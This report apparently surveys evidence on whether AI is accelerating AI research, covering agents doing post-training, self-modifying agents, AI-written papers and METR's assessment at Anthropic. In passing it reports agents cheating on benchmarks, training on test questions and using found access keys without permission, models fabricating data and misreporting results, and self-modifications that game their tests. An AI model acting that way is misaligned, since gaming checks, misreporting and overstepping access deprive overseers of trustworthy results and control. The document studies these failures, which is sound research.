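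The supply of human text is a separate problem. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 it will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are.

Synthetic data is the usual answer to a shortage of training data, especially in coding and mathematics, where a program can check a model's attempts. AI can also filter existing data and build new practice tasks, so even if much of AI's progress comes from better data, that would not by itself rule out a software explosion. Much of AI research resembles coding, whereas in biology the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. A data shortage therefore seems less likely to stop AI from improving AI software than to stop the resulting systems from becoming equally good at everything else.

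### A trial inside a laboratory

More statistics on company budgets are unlikely to settle whether compute is a hard limit, because staff, chips and the size of training runs have all grown together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory instead give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute.

In a simple version, some teams would get their normal resources, and others would get ten times the labour, ten times the compute, or ten times both. Each team would try to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a set standard. AI agents could supply the extra labour, which would be much cheaper than hiring people and closer to the situation in question. In the earlier example, ten times the labour alone produces 43 per cent as much research effort as ten times both if labour can easily replace compute, but only 18 per cent as much if it is a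 poor substitute.

The laboratory would then have to repeat the trial with a much larger target model and test the winning ideas in full-size training runs. If teams needed ten times the experimental compute to make the same progress on a model ten times as large, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate would be about right. If small experiments still worked about as well as before, a fixed stock of chips would be a much smaller obstacle.

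Only a few companies have enough compute to run full-size tests, and every test would take chips away from their own next model. As a far cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but from people who already decide how to divide a budget between salaries and chips.

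## Whether AI agents can do open-ended research

A trial of that kind would use AI agents as extra researchers, and forecasts of a software explosion assume that companies could run millions of them. An agent can replace a researcher only if it can do the whole job, which has roughly five stages: choosing a question, designing a test, carrying it out, judging the result and deciding what to do next. For example, a researcher who wonders why a model loses track of long instructions has to turn that into a question an experiment could answer and choose data that would make the answer convincing. They then run the experiment, interpret the result, and decide whether to continue, change the design or drop the idea.

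By late 2026, agents could carry out many experiments without help. They were much weaker at the other stages of research unless a program could score their work.

### Training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do post-training. An agent gets a small language model that has only been pretrained, and has ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score on a given test. It has to find or write training data, choose a method and run the training. People have already chosen the question and how to judge the answer.

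In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, while the versions that the models' developers had post-trained averaged 51.1 per cent. The agents tested included Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Agents did better with a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought one Google model to 89 per cent on a test of calling software tools, a higher score than Google's own post-trained version.

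Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives these scores, in per cent, for the small model Qwen3-4B:

| Who did the post-training | All seven tests | Calling software tools | School mathematics | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 13.6 |
| The model's developer | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 49.2 |

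On average, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 79 per cent of the distance from the starting model to the developer's version. The March average included other starting models, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A clear score saves people from grading every attempt, but someone still has to check how the agent got it.

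Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, also had a score to improve. Several agents worked in parallel on ways to train a stronger model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem similar to the one people would face in supervising AI more capable than themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, class it as a task that a program can grade, and note that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. Anthropic has released several stronger models since April.

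*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that post-trained a model with 30 billion weights in four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. The system repeatedly proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

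Partway through, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its score on the external test stayed flat. The system concluded that the internal score had become misleading and began to count a high internal score against a proposed change. It judged its own results and changed how it evaluated proposals, but it had the external score for comparison, and people had set the objective and the range of changes it could try.

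### Agents that keep their own improvements

Agents can also work on themselves. In 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead. A coding agent edits its own code, the system scores the new version on software problems, and an archive stores the promising versions so that later ones can branch off from any of them. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose by 30 percentage points, more than doubling.

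A research agent that improves itself is a closer test of open-ended research than bug fixing, which is only part of research. Huxiu describes one called AIDE², which ran for eight days in 2026 without human help. It examined its own code, proposed changes and tried them on AI research tasks. Results on hidden tests determined which changes were kept, and each accepted version carried out the next round. The agent found seven successive improvements to its search strategy, its memory and its handling of long inputs. The improved agent matched or beat a hand-built research agent on four kinds of test it had not practised for, including weather prediction. On another unfamiliar set of tasks, its rate of cheating fell from 55 to 32 per cent.

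Testing every new version takes a lot of computing, and a newer system, ELITE, is designed to avoid most of it. It makes several variants of an agent, compares their code and merges compatible changes, without using task scores to choose between them. In November 2026 it raised an agent's score on a harder set of software problems from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent in the same comparison but took almost nine times as long.

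Improvements of this kind do not always carry over to other work. Sakana AI has seen self-modifications that pass their tests and then fail in use. In September 2026 another system, RRSI, added a critic to detect changes aimed at one particular test and a component to remove changes whose benefits don't outweigh their drawbacks. It scored up to 6.0 points higher than unrestricted self-modification on the tasks used to improve it and up to 4.3 points higher on unfamiliar ones.

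AIDE², ELITE and RRSI all rewrite the software around a language model without changing the model. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviewed 45 self-improving systems and found that the procedure for making improvements is almost always a program people wrote, so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". In 69 per cent of the systems, the target was one a machine could check. Zhang and colleagues found that many of these systems level off. The fixed targets help to explain why, since an agent can run out of gains on a fixed test and has no way to pick a better one.

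### One workshop paper out of three

Sakana AI's best-known system, the AI Scientist, is meant to carry out a whole research project, from the idea to a finished paper and a review of it. The first version, from 2024, produced papers at a cost of about $15 each, according to Chen and colleagues. *Nature* published the research on 26 March 2026, a year after the main test of the papers' quality. In that test, the team submitted three papers by the second version to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main AI conferences, where reviewers did not know who had written them. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

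A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, where researchers often present early or minor results, and it accepts a much larger share of submissions than the conference does. Reviewing is also erratic. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. Suppose a weak paper has a 30 per cent chance of getting into a workshop. The chance that at least one of three such papers gets in is then:

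1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

The AI Scientist can therefore produce a paper that passes for a modest contribution, but one success in three attempts is little evidence of how reliably it does so. The number of attempts is public, which matters because, as Kirgis and colleagues warn, a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and report only the acceptances.

In 2025, another system, Intology's Zochi, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. That is a higher standard, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

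In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to produce a machine learning paper using six AI agents, each responsible for one stage of the work. Three attempts failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating the idea. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science, a new, experimental venue that required an AI as first author and used both human and AI reviewers.

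Some of the problems they list are practical, such as losing track of a long task or knowing too little about the subject. Others concern judgement. The agents drifted away from ideas that proved hard to implement, announced success despite obvious failures, and had a weak sense of which experiments are worth doing ("scientific taste"). These agents, like those behind the AI Scientist's workshop paper, ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so some of the weaknesses could have disappeared by now.

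### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues gave newer models a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked an agent to write its own paper on it. The agent could not look up the answer. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

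One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, rented GPUs and full internet access. Both ran on Opus 4.8 with a high reasoning setting.

The personas paper received a 2 and the tables paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The logs record how the agents performed at each stage after the choice of question.

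The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small sets of hand-picked or invented examples, and dropped them at the first disappointing result. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

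The agents carried out the experiments with almost no trouble. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of tests. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

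The agents also reported their negative results honestly, but developers cannot count on this. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which seven leading models faced a task that was impossible because the data were missing. All seven made up data, and only some admitted it.

The agents could have AI reviewers judge their drafts. A reviewer built into the system rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. But it listed the fatal flaws among minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were accurate but dull. Since both papers were poor, the results don't show whether the AI reviewer can recognise a good paper or would reject any paper.

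The agents' worst failures were in deciding what to do next. Both gave up their most ambitious aim within ten hours, and neither tried a fundamentally new approach afterwards, although they could have started copies of themselves with no memory of the failed approaches. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. A graduate student whose draft had been rejected would probably have kept working with a day and that much money left.

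Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup had caused the first agent's problems. Unlike the first agent, which underspent, this one used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses. It found a suitable real data set, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. Otherwise it made similar mistakes, including running experiments too small to be conclusive.

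This result comes from only two questions, which is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that runaway self-improvement is not imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Even so, most of the complaints were about basic problems such as hand-picked data, which a reviewer with different views would probably have raised too.

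The models are a bigger limitation. Anthropic had restricted what its stronger model, Fable 5, could do in AI research, so the team could not test it properly. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers it the automated research intern he had been hoping for, but interns do not normally have to choose their own projects.

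### When agents choose the question

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own research questions and wrote five papers on them. Two AI models that had not taken part each reviewed every paper twice. Their average marks out of 5 were 4.4 and 3.8 for correctness, 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty, and lower still for how widely the findings applied. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the design of the experiment. Agents that choose such questions will often get correct results that teach readers little.

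AI reviewers may be poor judges of whether a research proposal is sound. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,099 proposals, based on papers that human reviewers had already rated for soundness. All twelve leading models tested tended to be too optimistic about the proposals. Developers can at least measure how well models judge soundness and try to improve it. Chen and colleagues think it is harder to come up with the range of possible questions and to notice when a question is no longer worth answering. An agent could keep improving its score on such a question with nothing in its loop to stop it.

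### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI looked for the same weaknesses in ordinary research work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks like those its own staff do, including designing experiments, drafting short reports and analysing AI data centres (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help and about as much background information as a new employee would have.

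Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 per cent, so their work met about two-thirds of the requirements Epoch would set for a person. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work at this level still fails, because someone has to find and fix every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this flaw in its own design as a key finding about those models.

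Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that has to evaluate its own work.

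AI can meet the standard on some simpler work. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and its staff now use AI for the task.

### A clear score and a sense of taste

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well at post-training and badly in the shadow evaluations, so weak models cannot be the only reason for the contrast. The tasks also differ in whether they give the agent a clear score. With one, an agent can make progress by trying many changes and keeping those that work. If one change in fifty helps and each takes ten minutes to test, it will find an improvement about every eight hours, even if it cannot tell good ideas from bad ones in advance. Without a score, someone has to interpret each result, and the agent needs taste to choose which few ideas to try and to recognise a promising result.

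Much of the field depends on such scores, as the survey by Chen and colleagues shows. The survey sorts papers by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. In nearly all the papers, an automatic signal guides the system, while people review the results and decide whether to use them. The survey's table leaves out 60 papers on theory and safety.

| What the system improves | Papers | What it can do without a person | What still relies on people |
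|---|---|---|---|
| Its answers, memory and tools | 393 | Revise work that fails a test and save useful methods | Supplying a sound test |
| Its weights | 340 | Set itself problems and learn from them when a program can check the answers | Keeping the training tied to real problems |
| The judge that scores its work | 318 | Rewrite grading rules and train new judges | Confirming that the judge still rewards good work |
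| AI research | 139 | Search for faster programs and run repeated rounds of post-training | Setting the aim and deciding whether a finding matters |

The systems with the strongest results use the most reliable signals. Proof checkers are the most reliable, followed by tests that run code, AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern across the papers, not a measured law. Their survey also misses companies' unpublished work, which could include the most advanced work.

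AI agents could quickly get better at open-ended research if a program could grade it reliably. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could then train agents on open-ended questions much as they now train them on code. This has already begun for post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of scored practice tasks and use them to teach a model to do post-training. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models are getting better even at tasks that are hard to score.

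A company might also be able to accelerate AI progress without much research taste. If most gains come from faster code and better training recipes, which a program can measure, agents could find them by trial and error while a few people chose the directions. Clark's view that AI research is mostly methodical engineering supports this possibility. But if the returns from such tuning soon run out, progress would depend on new ideas on the scale of the transformer, and on someone recognising them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' work is open-ended. Epoch AI has begun to investigate this by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

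### How to tell when the gap has closed

A convincing test would need many more than two questions. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so an agent as good as the average author would have both of its papers rejected 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75). With 40 papers, the same agent should get about ten accepted, and bad luck could hardly explain 40 rejections.

The graders should also compare the agents' work with people's without knowing which is which. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives scientists three follow-ups, written by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to one of their own papers. The follow-ups appear in random order and without the models' names. Adding one by a human researcher with the same time and computing power would show whether the best agent is as good as a person.

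Organisers could supply an unpublished question for half of the 40 papers, as in the shadow evaluations. For the other half, they would name only a broad field, and the agents and human researchers would have to find their own questions. Everyone would submit every paper they finished, so that nobody could hide failures. They could also abandon a project and explain why. Independent teams would then try to reproduce the main findings.

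If experts rated the agents' papers as highly as the human ones in both halves, and the findings held up equally often, agents would have shown that they can do all five stages once. The organisers would then let the agents choose their own projects for several more rounds, building on their earlier results. Agents that only combine familiar ideas well should start to repeat themselves or pursue ever smaller questions, as the personas agent did within a week. If their ratings kept matching those of human teams working for just as long, research taste would no longer be a reason to expect the loop to stall.

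## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

AI can speed up research without choosing the questions, and companies already give it much of the other work. Counts of code are the easiest evidence of this speedup to collect, but the weakest. The best evidence so far comes from an outside investigation at Anthropic, only part of which is public.

### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the share at a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Alphabet reports that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

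These shares don't measure how much time AI saved or whether the code was worth writing. Compilers have produced nearly all machine code for decades, and programmers still have plenty of work.

Another of Anthropic's measures is more informative because it covers research and development work as a whole. The share of this work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. But people tend to hand over the easiest tasks first, and the share doesn't directly measure how much faster the work gets done. If AI did its 26 per cent instantly and Anthropic's staff divided the rest among themselves, they would finish everything in 74 per cent of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast.

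### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Research has probably sped up much less.

Suppose a project used to take ten days, with five spent writing code and five on work that AI can't speed up, such as deciding what to test and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes about 0.6 days and the project takes about 5.6. The researcher completes projects about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

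The same limit should apply to the amount of code engineers write. If every project needs a fixed amount, an engineer who completes at most twice as many projects writes at most twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, makes this point in an analysis of Anthropic's figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers now write more code per project, or that the share of their work AI can't speed up was always less than half. The extra code may go into more thorough tests, or into ideas that nobody would have bothered to try before. It has some value, but probably less per line than the code engineers would have written anyway.

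### What developers believe and what a trial measured

People who use AI for technical work report large productivity gains. In a METR survey from early 2026, respondents estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median estimate from Anthropic's staff was 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a lower estimate of 1.6 times from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

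Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks how the survey question was worded and how long employees spent answering it. Someone who writes code four times as fast may answer "four" without considering the rest of the job. METR (2026) raised similar problems in a review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

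In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced developers work through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20 per cent.

That result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code extremely well, and it should not be taken as a measure of what AI does now. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) point towards a speed-up. But the experiment has become harder to run, because many developers no longer want to do tasks without AI. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate its benefits. The 2025 trial still shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

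### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

Testing what models can do avoids the problem of self-reports. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent success rate.

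In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Forecasters extend this trend to estimate when AI could handle projects that last months.

A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds on half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. It can still be unreliable on shorter tasks. If it succeeded on 88 per cent of one-hour tasks and 50 per cent of 27-hour tasks, then on the S-shaped curve usually fitted to such data, its success rate would be 80 per cent on tasks of about 2.7 hours. A researcher who delegated a day's work to it would have to check the result carefully.

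Time horizons show that AI can take on larger pieces of research, but not how much faster a company then improves its models. A company could also get longer horizons just by buying more training compute. An investigator needs the company's internal records to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of AI's help with research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and Anthropic's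 own analyses of how much AI was helping. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

The published part of the analysis relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one scale, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny give these results:

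| Estimate | Pace compared with the period before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

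Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times their old pace, gaining about as much in one year as they previously did in two. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than other developers do, in which case Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide.

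METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed to the gains of late 2025. It had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal Slack polls, some put their speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these polls little weight. AI systems had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact part of model training, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

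Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say when a conclusion depended on redacted material, and warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the 1.9 figure in some detail but mostly have to trust METR's judgement about the 80 per cent.

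### Did a new kind of training cause the speed-up?

The acceleration might have a different cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were too weak at the time for anyone to credit them with that speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models.

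Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their change came in late 2025 and is visible even in the public models. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

Anthropic's earlier statements give this explanation some support. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes the company attributing the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. The forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also fits the data well.

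These objections are strongest for the start of the acceleration, where METR sees other causes. They are weaker for late 2026, because the models available by then could help far more than those available when Mythos Preview was being developed. If progress settles at the new pace, both explanations will remain possible. A second speed-up without a comparable change in training methods or compute would be evidence that AI was the cause.

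### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that total while compute still contributes one unit, algorithms have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms originally contributed two-thirds of the progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

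Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of labour, so tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates that it initially required 4 to 9 times as much labour. Maintaining the faster pace takes more labour as the easier ideas run out, so she puts the present requirement very roughly at 10 times.

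That is close to the highest answers in Anthropic's polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that their agreement is weak support. The calculation is more useful for judging whether a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. In the earlier example where compute and labour were poor substitutes, no amount of labour could double research effort. If AI has made algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast mainly by adding labour, that example must be too pessimistic.

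### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

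METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so the announcement does not mean that AI has already doubled the pace.

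### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can double its pace once without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author also works at METR, express the condition for such an acceleration as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the return to research, r in the earlier growth equation, at 1. They take the effect of algorithms on capability from the historical link between training compute and ECI scores, which gives about 6.5. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms therefore adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score (6.5 × ln 2).

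The middle term is the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one ECI point. Nobody has measured it well, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. In other words, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must double research effort to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

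To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time and take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff survey at face value:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.087

That is about 9 per cent per point, so the strength of the whole loop is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold would have required research effort to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points.

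The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's work, which is only one input to research. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and expect the middle term to keep growing.

They also suggest a way to estimate this term without surveys. Each extra ECI point seems to make an AI researcher as useful as 1.16 to 1.35 of the previous ones. The benefit to research as a whole also depends on how much of the work AI does, which they estimate from AI's share of research spending. Even at the top of that range, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach 15 per cent. No company has published that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the portion of its research compute devoted to internal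 coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Narrow gains and growth spurts

The loop needs only the narrow skill of improving AI algorithms, so progress in those algorithms could accelerate while most other work changes little. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a general one. It would probably extend to other tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and much of software, while messier fields would progress more slowly.

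METR's estimate has the same limitation, because the AECI measures performance on tasks with checkable answers. A model could gain 29 points on it without getting better at choosing research questions. But narrow progress might also lead to broader progress. For example, a system optimizing only for test scores could discover a way for models to keep learning efficiently while in use, which would help with nearly everything.

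Even a narrow acceleration may come in spurts, because AI helps with some parts of building a model more than others. Suppose a training process consists of two parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Each round of research halves the compute that part needs:

| Round | Part that AI improves | Other part | Total | Gain over the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
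| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 20 per cent |
| 3 | 6.3 | 50 | 56.3 | 11 per cent |
| 4 | 3.1 | 50 | 53.1 | 6 per cent |

By the last round, progress has nearly stopped, even though AI does its part of the work as well as it did in the first. Progress would speed up again if AI learned to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures. The doubled pace at Anthropic could be a temporary early gain of this kind. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but that period is too short to rule this out.

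### Evidence since September

Cunningham and colleagues published their calculation in September 2026, before METR's assessment and the latest staff polls. If Cotra is right that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by 10, and labour counts for half of research effort, total effort has risen by a factor of about 3.2. That is an average of about 7 per cent per point over 16 ECI points. Anthropic's newest models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average further. METR's assessment therefore makes a large speed-up more credible but does not show that the loop has reached the threshold.

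The polls are weak evidence of a steeper recent rise, though they do give a reason to measure the recent trend properly. The twelvefold gain reported in October was among the highest answers in an informal poll. If staff really went from a fourfold gain in April to a twelvefold gain in October, their productivity tripled in six months. That would exceed 15 per cent per point if the models they used in October scored less than about 7 points above Mythos Preview.

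The threshold is at least as uncertain as these estimates. It falls to about 7 per cent if algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and rises to 18 per cent if they become only 2.5 times as efficient. OpenAI's rapid increase in coding agents also suggests that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes. If so, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold should be higher. On present evidence, the loop is more likely below the threshold than above it, but no one can rule out that it has recently crossed it.

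### What companies would have to publish

Companies already have much of the information that would narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could share publicly, including:

| Data | What they would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving |
| Research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI | How fast research effort is growing, and which input might hold it back |
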